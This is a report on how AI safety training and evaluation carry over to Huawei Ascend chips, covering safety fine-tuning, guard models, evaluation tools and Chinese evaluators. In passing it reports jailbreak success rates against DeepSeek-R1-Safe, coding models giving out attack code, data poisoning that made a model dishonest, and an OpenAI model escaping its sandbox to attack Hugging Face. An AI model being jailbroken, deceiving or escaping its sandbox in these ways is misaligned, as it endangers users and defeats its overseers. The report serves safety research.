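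The choice of training examples can affect safety more than the choice of chip. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* found that training on safe answers copied from DeepSeek-R1 barely improved safety. The researchers identified five risky patterns in the data, and addressing them improved safety substantially. Short or template-based reasoning worked about as well as long reasoning. Shorter examples also take less computation, which helps teams with few chips.

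Preference learning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better (y⁺) and one worse (y⁻). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs with this loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and β controls how closely the new model stays to it. DPO has to process two answers per prompt and needs another 16 gigabytes for the frozen copy of an 8-billion-parameter model, unless the team computes the copy's probabilities beforehand. It uses the same kinds of operation as SFT, so a chip that handles one should handle the other.

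In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and a scorer rates them. The scorer can be a fixed rule, another language model, or a reward model that developers have trained on people's preferences. A popular algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards r:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a request for malware. Six are refusals and get a reward of 1, while two contain the malware and get 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each refusal gets an advantage of +0.58 and each harmful answer −1.73. Training makes the refusals more likely and the harmful answers much less likely. If all eight are refusals, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. PPO, an older algorithm, trains another network to predict the reward,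 so it usually needs more memory.

### Copying parameters between two programs

Training programs such as Megatron are slow at generating text, so RL teams normally use a separate program built for it, such as vLLM. After each update, the training program has to send the new parameters to vLLM, or vLLM will keep generating answers with the old ones.

*WeightBridge* (2026), which presents a library for these transfers, explains that the two programs divide the model differently. For example, four training chips might each hold 1,024 rows of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, while two generation chips each hold 2,048 of its columns. Each generation chip needs a piece from every training chip, which makes eight pieces in all. The programs may also store the same matrix in different shapes or number formats, so the transfer has to convert it.

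In the simplest arrangement, both programs stop until every generation chip has the complete new model, so the slowest chip determines how long the pause lasts. *When Shards Fly* (2026) found that this pause took up about twice as large a share of each cycle for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as for an 8-billion-parameter one. Some systems keep generating during the transfer, but then part of the training data comes from an older version of the model.

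On NVIDIA hardware, the training program usually sends the parameters to the generation program through NVIDIA's NCCL library. vLLM Ascend added a way to send them through Huawei's HCCL in its release candidate of June 30, 2026, so this step no longer requires CUDA or NCCL. A team porting an RL library to Ascend can now use that code instead of writing its own.

RL was already possible on Ascend before then, because some training systems had their own transfer code. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), published in November, describes running GRPO on Ascend 910B3 chips with MindSpeed-RL, Huawei's RL library. The system converts each snapshot of the training parameters into a form vLLM can load. It uses vLLM 0.9.1, which is older than the December 2025 release, so a new feature in vLLM Ascend can take a long time to reach RL researchers.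 The paper is mainly about scheduling work so that chips don't sit idle while the few much longer answers in each batch finish.

Rounding causes a further problem in RL. Right after a transfer, the training and generation programs have the same parameters, so they should give the same probability to any answer:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y \mid x)} = 1$$

In practice, their kernels round differently. If the training program's probabilities were 0.1% higher for every token, ρ would be 1.001 to the power of 1,000, or about 2.7, for a 1,000-token answer. A systematic error like this can distort how strongly the model learns from an answer.

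vLLM Ascend has gained several features to reduce the mismatch. Its April release included experimental kernels whose results don't depend on batch size. It also added routing replay, which lets a mixture-of-experts model reuse in training the experts that it selected while writing the answer. In June the developers added support for a version of FlashAttention meant to make training and generation agree, but users had to wait for a package that was not yet public. A port can therefore be good enough for ordinary text generation and still cause trouble in RL.

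### DeepSeek-R1-Safe

Huawei announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe on September 18, 2025. It built the model with Zhejiang University's school of cyberspace security, starting from the open-weight DeepSeek-R1. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had no apparent part in the project. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*, calls the hardware "Ascend 1000" chips, apparently mistaking the number of chips for a product name.

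*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own paper, acknowledges that jailbreaks could make the original model produce dangerous content, such as instructions for making explosives. It rates the model's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o at the time.

Zhejiang University and Huawei's *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, the project's README, lists four steps:

1. The team assembled safety data in Chinese and English, based on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values". Each example has a safe answer and a chain of thought that reasons about safety.
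2. It trained the model on this data with supervision and added safety constraints.
3. It applied reinforcement learning, using "RLHF and other methods". RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.
4. It tested both safety and general ability.

Including the reasoning makes sense for a model that thinks at length before answering, because a safe final answer is little help if the reasoning before it contains harmful instructions. But the README omits the number of examples, the reward, the RL algorithm and any test scores. Its file list includes a script for running the model but none for training it. The software table specifies Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.6 but lists the versions of the Ascend driver, CANN and torch_npu only as "in development". Another team could follow the general method but not reproduce the training run.

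Anyone can download the finished model. Running it as the README describes takes at least eight Atlas 800T A2 servers with eight Ascend chips each, or 64 chips. The model takes up 1.34 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, while the chips have 64 gigabytes of memory each, about 4.1 terabytes in total. The setup probably has so much more memory than the model takes up because the script runs the model through MindSpeed-LLM, Huawei's training library, rather than a program designed to save memory. Few university safety groups have 64 Ascend chips, so most would have to port the model to other software to check Huawei's results.

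Huawei reported these figures:

| Test | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Plain harmful prompts, 14 types of threat | Blocked nearly 100% |
| Prompts disguised as scenarios, role play or coded text | Blocked about 40% |
| Overall defence score | 83% |
| Loss of general ability | Less than 1% |

Huawei also said the overall score was 8% to 15% better than those of Alibaba's Qwen-235B and the original DeepSeek-R1 under the same conditions.

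The 40% is the most informative number because someone who wants dangerous help will disguise the request, and three out of five disguised requests succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried three disguises would succeed at least once 94% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because real attempts resemble each other, but anyone with some patience could still break the model easily.

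The overall score depends heavily on the mix of prompts. If it is a simple average, the share of plain prompts w must satisfy

$$100w + 40(1-w) = 83$$

which gives w ≈ 0.72. With equal numbers of plain and disguised prompts, the same model would score 70%. Reuters quotes no breakdown of the improvement over the original R1, so it could have come mostly from plain prompts.

Press reports also don't distinguish between different kinds of safety. Reuters' opening sentence applies the near-100% figure to politically sensitive topics, but Huawei's statement covered toxic speech, political content and incitement to illegal activity together. An average of 99% over 14 equally large categories could include one category at 86%, and a category with few prompts could score much lower. Neither the README nor the press coverage gives a separate score for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons.

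Chinese rules on political content gave Huawei a reason to combine political topics with cyber and physical harm in its safety training, but success on political topics doesn't transfer easily to the other harms. A model can often detect a sensitive political question from its names and dates, whereas a request for part of a computer worm may look like ordinary programming, and a question about a toxin may come from a medical student. DeepSeek-R1-Safe is therefore good evidence that a team can train refusals into a very large model on Ascend, but weak evidence that such training works against the dangers that most concern AI safety researchers.

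The small loss of general ability is also hard to interpret. Jackson lists tests of knowledge, mathematical reasoning and counterfactual text generation. The AI Track's *Huawei and Zhejiang University Launch DeepSeek-R1-Safe at Huawei Connect 2025*, an article partly drafted with AI, names the benchmarks MMLU, GSM8K and C-Eval. These measure knowledge and maths, so they would not show whether the model had started refusing harmless questions about chemistry or computer security, a common side effect of safety training.

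Jackson contrasts the project with a Financial Times report that DeepSeek had tried to build its R2 model on Huawei hardware, run into technical problems and gone back to NVIDIA. The comparison overstates Huawei's achievement because R1-Safe started from a finished model, and safety training normally takes a small fraction of the computation needed to create one.

### Utilisation and the SLAI T-Rex run

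The post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026 provides much more technical detail. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute (SLAI) described what appears to be the same project in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026). Its headline result is a rise in model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into arithmetic the model needs:

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{operations needed per token} \times \text{tokens per second}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak operations per second}}$$

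MFU falls when a chip waits for data or repeats a calculation because there was no room to store the result. The team started from an open-source recipe with an MFU of 11.67% and raised it 2.93 times, to 34.22%. A chip with a peak of 300 trillion operations per second would go from 35 trillion useful operations per second to 103 trillion, and a 30-day job would take about 10 days. The result is respectable, since large training runs on NVIDIA chips often reach 30% to 45%. But MFU compares each chip only with its own peak, so the result doesn't show that the Ascend cluster was as fast as an NVIDIA one.

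Before the improvements, communication between chips took up 52% of the measured time, partly because each chip had only 64 gigabytes of memory and the team initially had to split each large matrix over four chips to fit the model. The team later kept each expert whole and split the attention layers over two chips instead of four, which reduced the communication between them.

The team also moved much of the data used by the optimiser, which updates the model's parameters, into the servers' main memory. At 12 bytes per parameter, this comes to 19.2 terabytes for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. To avoid long waits, the chip updates one block while it fetches the next and sends back the previous one.

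The rest of the gain came from better kernels. The backward kernel for DeepSeek's sparse attention accounted for 17% of computing time, but its vector arithmetic units were active for less than a tenth of that because it spent most of the time moving data and calculating addresses. AuraKernel, the team's AI agent for improving kernels, made this kernel 1.21 to 1.24 times as fast. Merging operations sometimes produced much larger speedups. The forward pass of SwiGLU, a standard part of each expert, ran 8.9 times as fast once a single kernel replaced a chain of them.

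Most of these improvements would also help safety training, because SFT, DPO and RL all use the same backward calculation. RL would benefit less because part of each run goes to writing answers. If writing answers takes 70% of a run's time and updating the model takes 30%, making the updates 2.93 times as fast shortens the whole run by only about a fifth.

Training also has to be stable, because a crash or an invalid number can ruin a run. SLAI trained the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 128 chips for 800 steps with no skipped steps or invalid values. The run used up to 839 million tokens, much more than a typical safety dataset contains.

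SLAI trained the models to solve operations research problems, such as planning deliveries and staffing shifts, and the project had nothing to do with safety. It trained them further on domain text and then used SFT, without reinforcement learning. V4-Pro's average score on four operations research benchmarks rose from 70.2% to 77.3%. The team checked V4-Flash for side effects on six general benchmarks of knowledge, programming and maths. None of these measures refusals, which is a gap because DeepSeek's R1 paper warns that further fine-tuning can damage a public model's built-in protections. The run may therefore have left the model less safe.

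### Which methods work in public libraries

Huawei and SLAI could draw on their own engineers or Huawei's. A smaller team depends on public training libraries, whose developers publish lists of what works on Ascend. ms-swift separates methods it supports from combinations of method and model that its developers have verified:

| Method | Status on Ascend | Verified models |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Supported | 15, with up to 35 billion parameters |
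| Reward model training | Supported | None listed |
| DPO | Supported | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B |
| PPO | Supported | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B |
| GRPO | Supported | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B |
| QLoRA | Not supported | None |

All the main methods of safety training are available on Ascend chips, but the developers have verified preference learning and reinforcement learning on only two fairly small models, both made by Alibaba. A team using GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter model may well succeed, but it would be doing some of the testing itself.

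The lack of QLoRA mostly affects teams with little hardware. QLoRA works like LoRA but compresses the frozen model to about four bits per parameter. A 32-billion-parameter model then takes up 16 gigabytes instead of 64, the entire memory of an Ascend 910B3. Researchers often use such low-memory methods to test how easily someone could remove an open-weight model's refusals.

LoRA is unreliable on some mixture-of-experts models because newer versions of the Transformers library store many experts in one array, which the LoRA code can't always handle. ms-swift's developers suggest training all the parameters instead, which takes far more memory. The problem comes from shared software and isn't specific to Ascend.

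VeOmni's table is organised by model and lists no RL. It marks Qwen3-Omni, a model that handles text, images and sound, as a prototype on Ascend, while ms-swift lists SFT of the same model as verified. Both can be right because the two libraries split the model across chips differently and use different kernels. Whether Ascend supports a method therefore depends on the library, the model and usually the software version.

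### Libraries made for safety training

PKU-Alignment, a group at Peking University, has published a library for safety training called safe-rlhf. Ordinary RLHF gives each answer one score, so a very helpful answer can make up for some harm. Safe RLHF scores helpfulness (R) and harm (C) separately and looks for the most helpful model whose average harm stays below a limit:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le 0$$

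During training, the program subtracts λC from the reward and raises λ whenever the answers are too harmful. This arithmetic doesn't depend on NVIDIA, but it takes a lot of memory. The PPO version uses the language model being trained, a frozen copy of it, two frozen scorers, and two networks that learn to predict the scores. If each of these six models has 7 billion parameters, the three that are learning take up 336 gigabytes and the three frozen ones take up 42. The total of 378 gigabytes fits on a server with eight 64-gigabyte Ascend chips, but leaves only 134 gigabytes for activations and for generating answers.

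The group wrote safe-rlhf for NVIDIA GPUs. Its newer library, align-anything, handles images and sound as well as text, and has offered an Ascend installation alongside the NVIDIA one. At least one Chinese safety group has therefore supported Ascend.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *SafeWork R1* uses large-scale RL with several verifiers, which are programs or models that each check answers against a different principle. The lab started from four existing models with 7 to 78 billion parameters, including some related to Qwen and Llama. The design doesn't require CUDA, but any verifier that is a large model needs chips during training, and on Ascend it would also need support in vLLM Ascend or similar software.

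### Guard models

Developers can also add protection without retraining the main model. A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, reads a user's prompt or the main model's answer and labels it safe or unsafe, and the service blocks unsafe text. DeepSeek reports in its R1 paper that adding its risk control system raised the model's safety from moderate to superior. This protects only people who use DeepSeek's service, because anyone who downloads R1 can run it without that system.

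Most guards need only ordinary inference, because they are small language models that read some text and write a few tokens. A guard with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, and checking a 1,000-token prompt takes about 16 trillion operations. A chip running at 40% of a peak of 300 trillion operations per second would finish that check in about 0.13 seconds. The guard can run on a different type of chip from the main model, since the two exchange only text.

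Ordinary inference on Ascend already works at large scale. In a two-hour sample that DeepSeek published on December 1, 2026, its service on Ascend 950 chips handled requests averaging 98,000 input tokens. TechNode reports that the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds. Speeds like this depend on caching, which lets the service reuse earlier work on most of the input.

Long inputs like these are a problem for guards on any chip. Our 8-billion-parameter guard would need about 13 seconds to process 98,000 tokens from scratch, not counting the extra computation for attention. To keep up with the main model, it would need a cache too, or have to check only the newest part of the conversation and risk missing an attack spread over several messages.

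Some guards need more than standard support. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard checks an answer while the main model is still writing it, using an extra output layer that scores every token, so the serving program must be able to run that layer. A guard that reads the main model's activations needs hooks and faces the same difficulties as an interpretability tool. Large guards can also be hard to port, as Yu found with the safety scorer based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A small guard based on a common design such as Qwen3 avoids most of these problems, though its operator should still check the blocking threshold on the new chip.

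## Evaluating models without control of the hardware

Most safety evaluations exchange only text with the model, so they are the easiest kind of safety work to move between hardware stacks. Evaluators in China already use many benchmarks from abroad. The chip matters when an evaluator wants to read activations, fine-tune the model before testing it, or run long agent tasks. Restricted tests and unreleased models spread much less easily, mostly for reasons unrelated to chips.

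### From a question to a score

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model refuses to help write malware. In Inspect, the framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the test goes through these steps:

1. Inspect reads one request from a dataset, together with a note on what counts as a safe answer.
2. A solver prepares the conversation. A simple solver just passes on the request, while a more elaborate one gives the model tools and lets it work for many turns.
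3. A provider, the part of Inspect that deals with one type of model service, converts the request into that service's format and sends it.
4. The service runs the model and returns the answer, along with details such as the number of tokens and the reason the model stopped.
5. A scorer rates the answer. For refusals, this is often a second language model with written instructions.
6. Inspect combines the ratings. If the model refused 870 of 1,000 requests, the refusal rate is 87%.

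The chip under test does its work in step 4, and nothing in the other steps depends on what kind it is. These two commands run the same test on different hardware:

```bash
inspect eval refusals.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna
inspect eval refusals.py --model vllm/Qwen/Qwen3-8B \
    --model-base-url http://my-server:8000/v1
```

Inspect can test an OpenAI model wherever OpenAI runs it, or an open-weight model on the evaluator's own server, which may run vLLM on NVIDIA chips or vLLM Ascend on Huawei's. AISI's *Model Providers* lists built-in support for the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as well as the large American ones. Inspect can also use any of the many services that accept requests in OpenAI's format. For other services, a programmer can add a provider by writing a `generate()` method, as AISI's *Model APIs* explains.

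Inspect keeps one vLLM server entry for each model name, so if a single run points the same model at two addresses, both sets of questions go to the first address. An evaluator comparing Ascend and NVIDIA chips this way could think they gave very similar results when only one of them had been tested. Running the two tests separately avoids this.

A network interface hides or fixes more than the chip. Anthropic's current interface rejects temperature settings, so an evaluator can't make Claude pick the most likely token every time. Separate classifiers can block a request before Claude answers it, and Inspect can then pass the request to another Claude model if the evaluator has turned that option on. The score therefore describes the whole service, including its filters, which can affect refusals far more than the small rounding differences between chips.

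### Local models in Inspect and OpenCompass

An evaluator who runs the model locally has to get it working on the chip first. Inspect leaves this to other programs, and their hardware support largely determines its own:

| Program used by Inspect | Route to an Ascend chip | Activations through Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers | Install torch_npu and set the device by hand | Yes |
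| vLLM | Use the vLLM Ascend plug-in | No |
| SGLang | Use SGLang's own Ascend version | No |
| TransformerLens | Load the model on the NPU before starting Inspect | Yes, through its hooks |
| nnterp | Should work through PyTorch | Yes |

These routes are inferred from how the programs work, not from published tests of Inspect on Ascend. AISI's instructions mostly assume NVIDIA hardware. When Inspect runs a model through Transformers, it checks only for a CUDA or Apple chip, much as TransformerLens does, so an Ascend user should specify `-M device=npu:0`. The suggested command for installing SGLang downloads a component built for CUDA 12.4. The simplest solution is usually to run the model in a separate program that already works on Ascend and give Inspect that program's address.

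OpenCompass is a similar tool from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Paul Triolo, in his part of the conference report by Graylin and colleagues, writes that it covers hundreds of language and multimodal benchmarks for both open and proprietary models. It tests Chinese more extensively than Western counterparts such as Stanford's HELM. OpenCompass saves a model's answers to files before scoring them, so a team can generate answers on one machine and grade them on another.

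OpenCompass can run local models through Transformers, vLLM or LMDeploy. LMDeploy comes from the same laboratory as OpenCompass and has supported Ascend since 2024, while Inspect users depend on outside plug-ins for Ascend support. The difference is small in practice because either framework can send questions to a model that someone else has already set up.

### Evaluations that still depend on the chip

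Inspect can save activations from models run through Transformers or nnterp, but it writes them to its log as text. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model produces 33 lists of 4,096 numbers for each token, or about 135 million numbers for a 1,000-token answer. At ten characters per number, one answer takes up roughly 1.4 gigabytes, which is manageable for a short test of a probe but impractical for a long agent run. TransformerLens models can't use tools in Inspect, which rules out most agent tests.

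Some tests fine-tune the model first, for instance to remove its refusals, and these are limited by gaps in Ascend's training libraries, such as the lack of QLoRA. But evaluators don't have to train and test on the same chip. A LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model is often smaller than 100 megabytes, so a team could train one on a rented NVIDIA GPU and copy it to the Ascend machine. Inspect can then test the original model and several adapted versions on one vLLM server.

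Long agent tasks don't need special access, but they use far more tokens. The following figures are an illustration and not anyone's actual bill. Suppose an evaluation has 100 tasks, each repeated five times because agents are inconsistent. In each run the agent takes 50 steps. It writes 500 tokens per step and gets 1,500 tokens back from its tools, so the conversation grows by 2,000 tokens each time. The model has to take in the whole conversation at every step:

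$$2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 50) = 2{,}550{,}000 \text{ input tokens per run}$$

Over 500 runs, this adds up to 1.275 billion input tokens and 12.5 million output tokens. With a cache, only about 50 million of the input tokens are new. The table assumes prices per million tokens of $1 for new input, $0.10 for cached input and $5 for output. For comparison, the first row has 1,000 questions, also repeated five times, with 200 input and 300 output tokens each.

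| Evaluation | New input | Cached input | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 1 million | 0 | 1.5 million | $8.50 |
| Agent tasks with a cache | 50 million | 1,225 million | 12.5 million | $235 |
| Agent tasks without a cache | 1,275 million | 0 | 12.5 million | $1,337.50 |

The chip affects evaluators using a paid service only through the price, while those using local chips have to wait for the computation. If a server reads 10,000 new tokens per second and writes 1,000, the agent tasks take about five hours with a perfect cache and 39 without one. A serving program with a faulty cache on a new chip could therefore delay a test by more than a day, even if every answer was correct. Caches can also fail on mature services. Anthropic's cache normally expires after five minutes, so when a tool takes longer than that, Inspect switches the rest of the task to a one-hour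 cache, which costs more to write.

The agent's tools usually run in containers, which are sealed-off environments on an ordinary processor. Many cybersecurity tests come with containers built for Intel and AMD processors, but Huawei's Ascend servers often use the company's Arm-based Kunpeng processors, which can't run these containers directly. The evaluator can run the containers on another machine, since the agent and its tools exchange only text.

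### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. According to Concordia's summary, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the platform scores models on capability and safety and calculates a risk index in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

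Most of the benchmarks named in the summary come from abroad:

| Benchmark | Origin | What it tests | Result in the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Center for AI Safety and partners | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyBench | Stanford University | Hacking exercises | Top score rose from 25 to 40 |
| CyberSecEval 2 | Meta | Exploiting software flaws | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
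| LAB-Bench SeqQA | FutureHouse | Understanding DNA and protein sequences | Best model 71.5, human experts 79 |
| StrongReject | UC Berkeley | Resistance to 31 jailbreak methods | 40% of models scored above 80 |
| MASK | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Honesty | Four models scored above 80 |
| SciKnowEval | Zhejiang University | Refusing harmful biology questions | 40% of models refused over 80% of them |

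The highest risk index to date rose over the year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. Reasoning models were much more capable than others but about equally safe. Risk indices stayed low in all four areas for the GPT and Claude families, while they rose and then fell in three areas for DeepSeek and Qwen. Concordia does not name any software or hardware in this summary. It would have had to use a network interface for closed models such as GPT and Claude, since nobody outside the companies that make them can download them.

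Access can still be a problem for a Chinese evaluator, because OpenAI began blocking API traffic from mainland China in July 2024. Having many NVIDIA chips would not remove that obstacle.

The 2025 scores are now old. In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform at the Shanghai conference on July 19, and announced in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise could come from changes in the platform's tests or scales, so the new indices shouldn't be compared directly with the 2025 percentages.

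### CAICT's anonymised tests

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, has run its own AI safety benchmark since 2024. In *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Ding (2026) explains that companies register to have their models assessed. CAICT planned to run its first tests of 2026 in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results. It usually leaves the models' names out of the results. This probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it means the results are of little use to someone choosing a model.

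CAICT's most detailed results concern 15 open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It tested them for ordinary faults, such as broken code, and for help with malware. It rated one model as controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* gives some of the underlying figures. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and models resisted requests to rewrite code maliciously only 53.7% of the time. Refusal rates fell below 40% under advanced prompt attacks.

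Much of CAICT's other testing has covered less dangerous failures. The original benchmark included topics such as a model's "appeal for power", but a May 2025 update reported only on hallucinations, according to the ChinAI newsletter's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*. All 15 models in one set of results hallucinated more than 10% of the time. CAICT and Ant Group also tested DeepSeek-R1 and found sensitive content in 6% of its reasoning, which matters for Chinese content rules even when the final answer contains none.

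Benchmark 2.0, from February 2026, adds categories for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, along with tests for agents and particular industries. CAICT's first results of the year covered agents that run on users' own devices. The agents rarely produced harmful text, but many didn't reliably refuse to carry out harmful tasks. *AI Safety in China #26* notes that the tests planned for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new framework, so CAICT has adopted the categories faster than it has tested for them.

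### Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk thresholds

Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own InternLM models, so its evaluators have experience that outside testers often lack. Triolo points out that a thorough evaluation may require training checkpoints, activations and knowledge of how safety training changed the model, as well as answers to prompts.

The laboratory wrote a framework for frontier AI risks with Concordia. The laboratory's safety group, AI45Lab, lists scheming, self-replication and fraud by groups of agents among the risks. Evaluators compare each model with a yellow line, which is an early warning, and a red line, which marks a danger that should stop development or deployment. In the first round, every recent frontier model the laboratory tested stayed below the red lines. In a later round, contaminating 1% to 5% of the data was enough to make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects.

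Its cyberattack benchmark, PACEbench, developed with two other Chinese institutions, tests models against several computers and real defences. In the first tests, in 2025, none of the seven models could get past defences such as a web application firewall, and the researchers concluded that models didn't yet pose a serious threat. That conclusion is now out of date. Triolo mentions an OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox and attacked the company Hugging Face in 2026. A benchmark like this stays useful only if someone keeps running it on new models.

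### What crosses borders

A test set of 1,000 short questions takes up less than a megabyte. The instructions for a grading model fit on a page or two, and a list of risk categories is shorter still. None of these has to be ported to a new chip, which helps explain why Concordia could assemble a platform from so many foreign benchmarks. Evaluators abroad can use Chinese tests too. A Beijing institute offers ForesightSafety-Bench, which tests for risks from AI agents, AI in science and catastrophic misuse, as a public download.

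The main work in adopting a test is often deciding whether it measures what the new user cares about. CAICT finds that Chinese and foreign benchmarks use similar methods, but that foreign ones focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws and values. A grader that works in English may also misjudge indirect refusals in Chinese. Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memorization.

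Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs a new Chinese working group on AI safety standards, has called for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. This would save repeated work, but a certificate would need to specify the software, filters and hardware used in the test. Otherwise, countries might accept a test of one DeepSeek service as valid for a differently configured copy of the same model.

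Developers and governments keep the most sensitive tests private because a detailed biology exam could help someone make a weapon. WMDP is public partly because its developers removed the most dangerous information, so it measures hazardous knowledge only indirectly. Other tests are hard to copy because they need elaborate setups. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), for example, describes practice networks of 25 to 50 computers that a developer built with Carnegie Mellon University.

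A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even its owner can't look into, lets evaluators use private tests without handing them over. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the evaluation institute AVERI used one to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google and AVERI first approved the code, and the hardware proved that it was running that code. AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's encrypted parameters then entered the enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private questions.

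With this method, the choice of chip matters again, because both sides have to trust the proof the hardware produces. A Western evaluator using it on an Ascend server would probably have to trust security keys from Huawei, and a Chinese evaluator faces the same problem with American hardware.

Access to unreleased models depends on agreements or law. OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of GPT-5 Thinking, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Confidentiality agreements covered the pre-release tests, so the assessors needed OpenAI's approval to publish. In the European Union, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures since August 2, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’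 Safety Claims*. She argues that companies still decide for themselves what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and that the office can't easily see those choices. By contrast, the UK's AISI states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

Triolo sees a similar gap at Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has the technical skill to evaluate frontier models. He finds little public evidence that it has legal authority to make Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Baidu hand over proprietary models before release. It is also unclear whether its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions. The laboratory also develops models and has commercial interests, so rivals would have reason to hesitate before giving it early access.

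## What published work shows about delays

Published papers show that Chinese researchers take up new interpretability methods within months, but they contain very little evidence of how long those methods take to reach Chinese chips. In the best-documented Chinese project, the hardware named is an NVIDIA A100, and nobody seems to have published a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on Ascend chips.

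### What a hardware delay would look like

If the hardware split slows the adoption of safety methods, Chinese teams with NVIDIA chips should adopt a new method about as fast as teams abroad, and Chinese teams with Ascend chips should adopt it later. If law, money or lack of interest caused the delay, Chinese teams would be late whichever chip they used.

Delays should also be longer for methods that require more from the chip. A new set of test questions should reach Ascend users almost immediately, because using it only involves sending text to the model and reading its replies. Attribution graphs should take longer, because they require hooks and backward kernels.

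Papers can test these predictions only if teams publish what they do, and Chinese companies publish little about safety. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, describes a SemiAnalysis review of 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, and only nine of those results were available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models, though the companies may have tested them privately. Outsiders would therefore be unlikely to hear whether a company had ported a safety tool to Ascend in a week or given up after six months.

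### Counting Chinese safety papers

Universities publish much more. Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation behind the risk monitoring platform, counts their papers together with everyone else's. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found an average of nearly 15 papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, up from six a month in the seven months before. Its database held more than 700 papers by November 2025, according to its newsletter issue *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) quotes two monthly figures from Concordia AI's latest report, released on July 14, 2026.

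| Period | Papers per month |
|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 |
| May 2024 to November 2025 | About 30 |
| June 2025 alone | Around 36 |
| April 2026 alone | 57 |

The figure of 30 papers a month is calculated from the other figures. The first 13 months account for about 130 papers (7 × 6 + 6 × 15 = 132), which leaves roughly 570 for the next 19 months.

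Monthly output of Chinese safety research rose more than ninefold in about three years while the export controls were in force, so the controls didn't stop it from growing. It might have grown faster without them, and AI research of every kind grew over the same period. April 2026 may also have been an unusually busy month.

Concordia's inclusion rules limit what its counts can show about hardware. It counts preprints and published papers only if they study frontier models, mostly large models or AI models for scientific research, and Chinese authors contributed substantially. The rules don't mention chips, and researchers can have done the work abroad. For example, Concordia's 2024 report names a ByteDance team among China's key safety groups but leaves ByteDance Research out of its breakdown by city because researchers in the United States did the relevant work.

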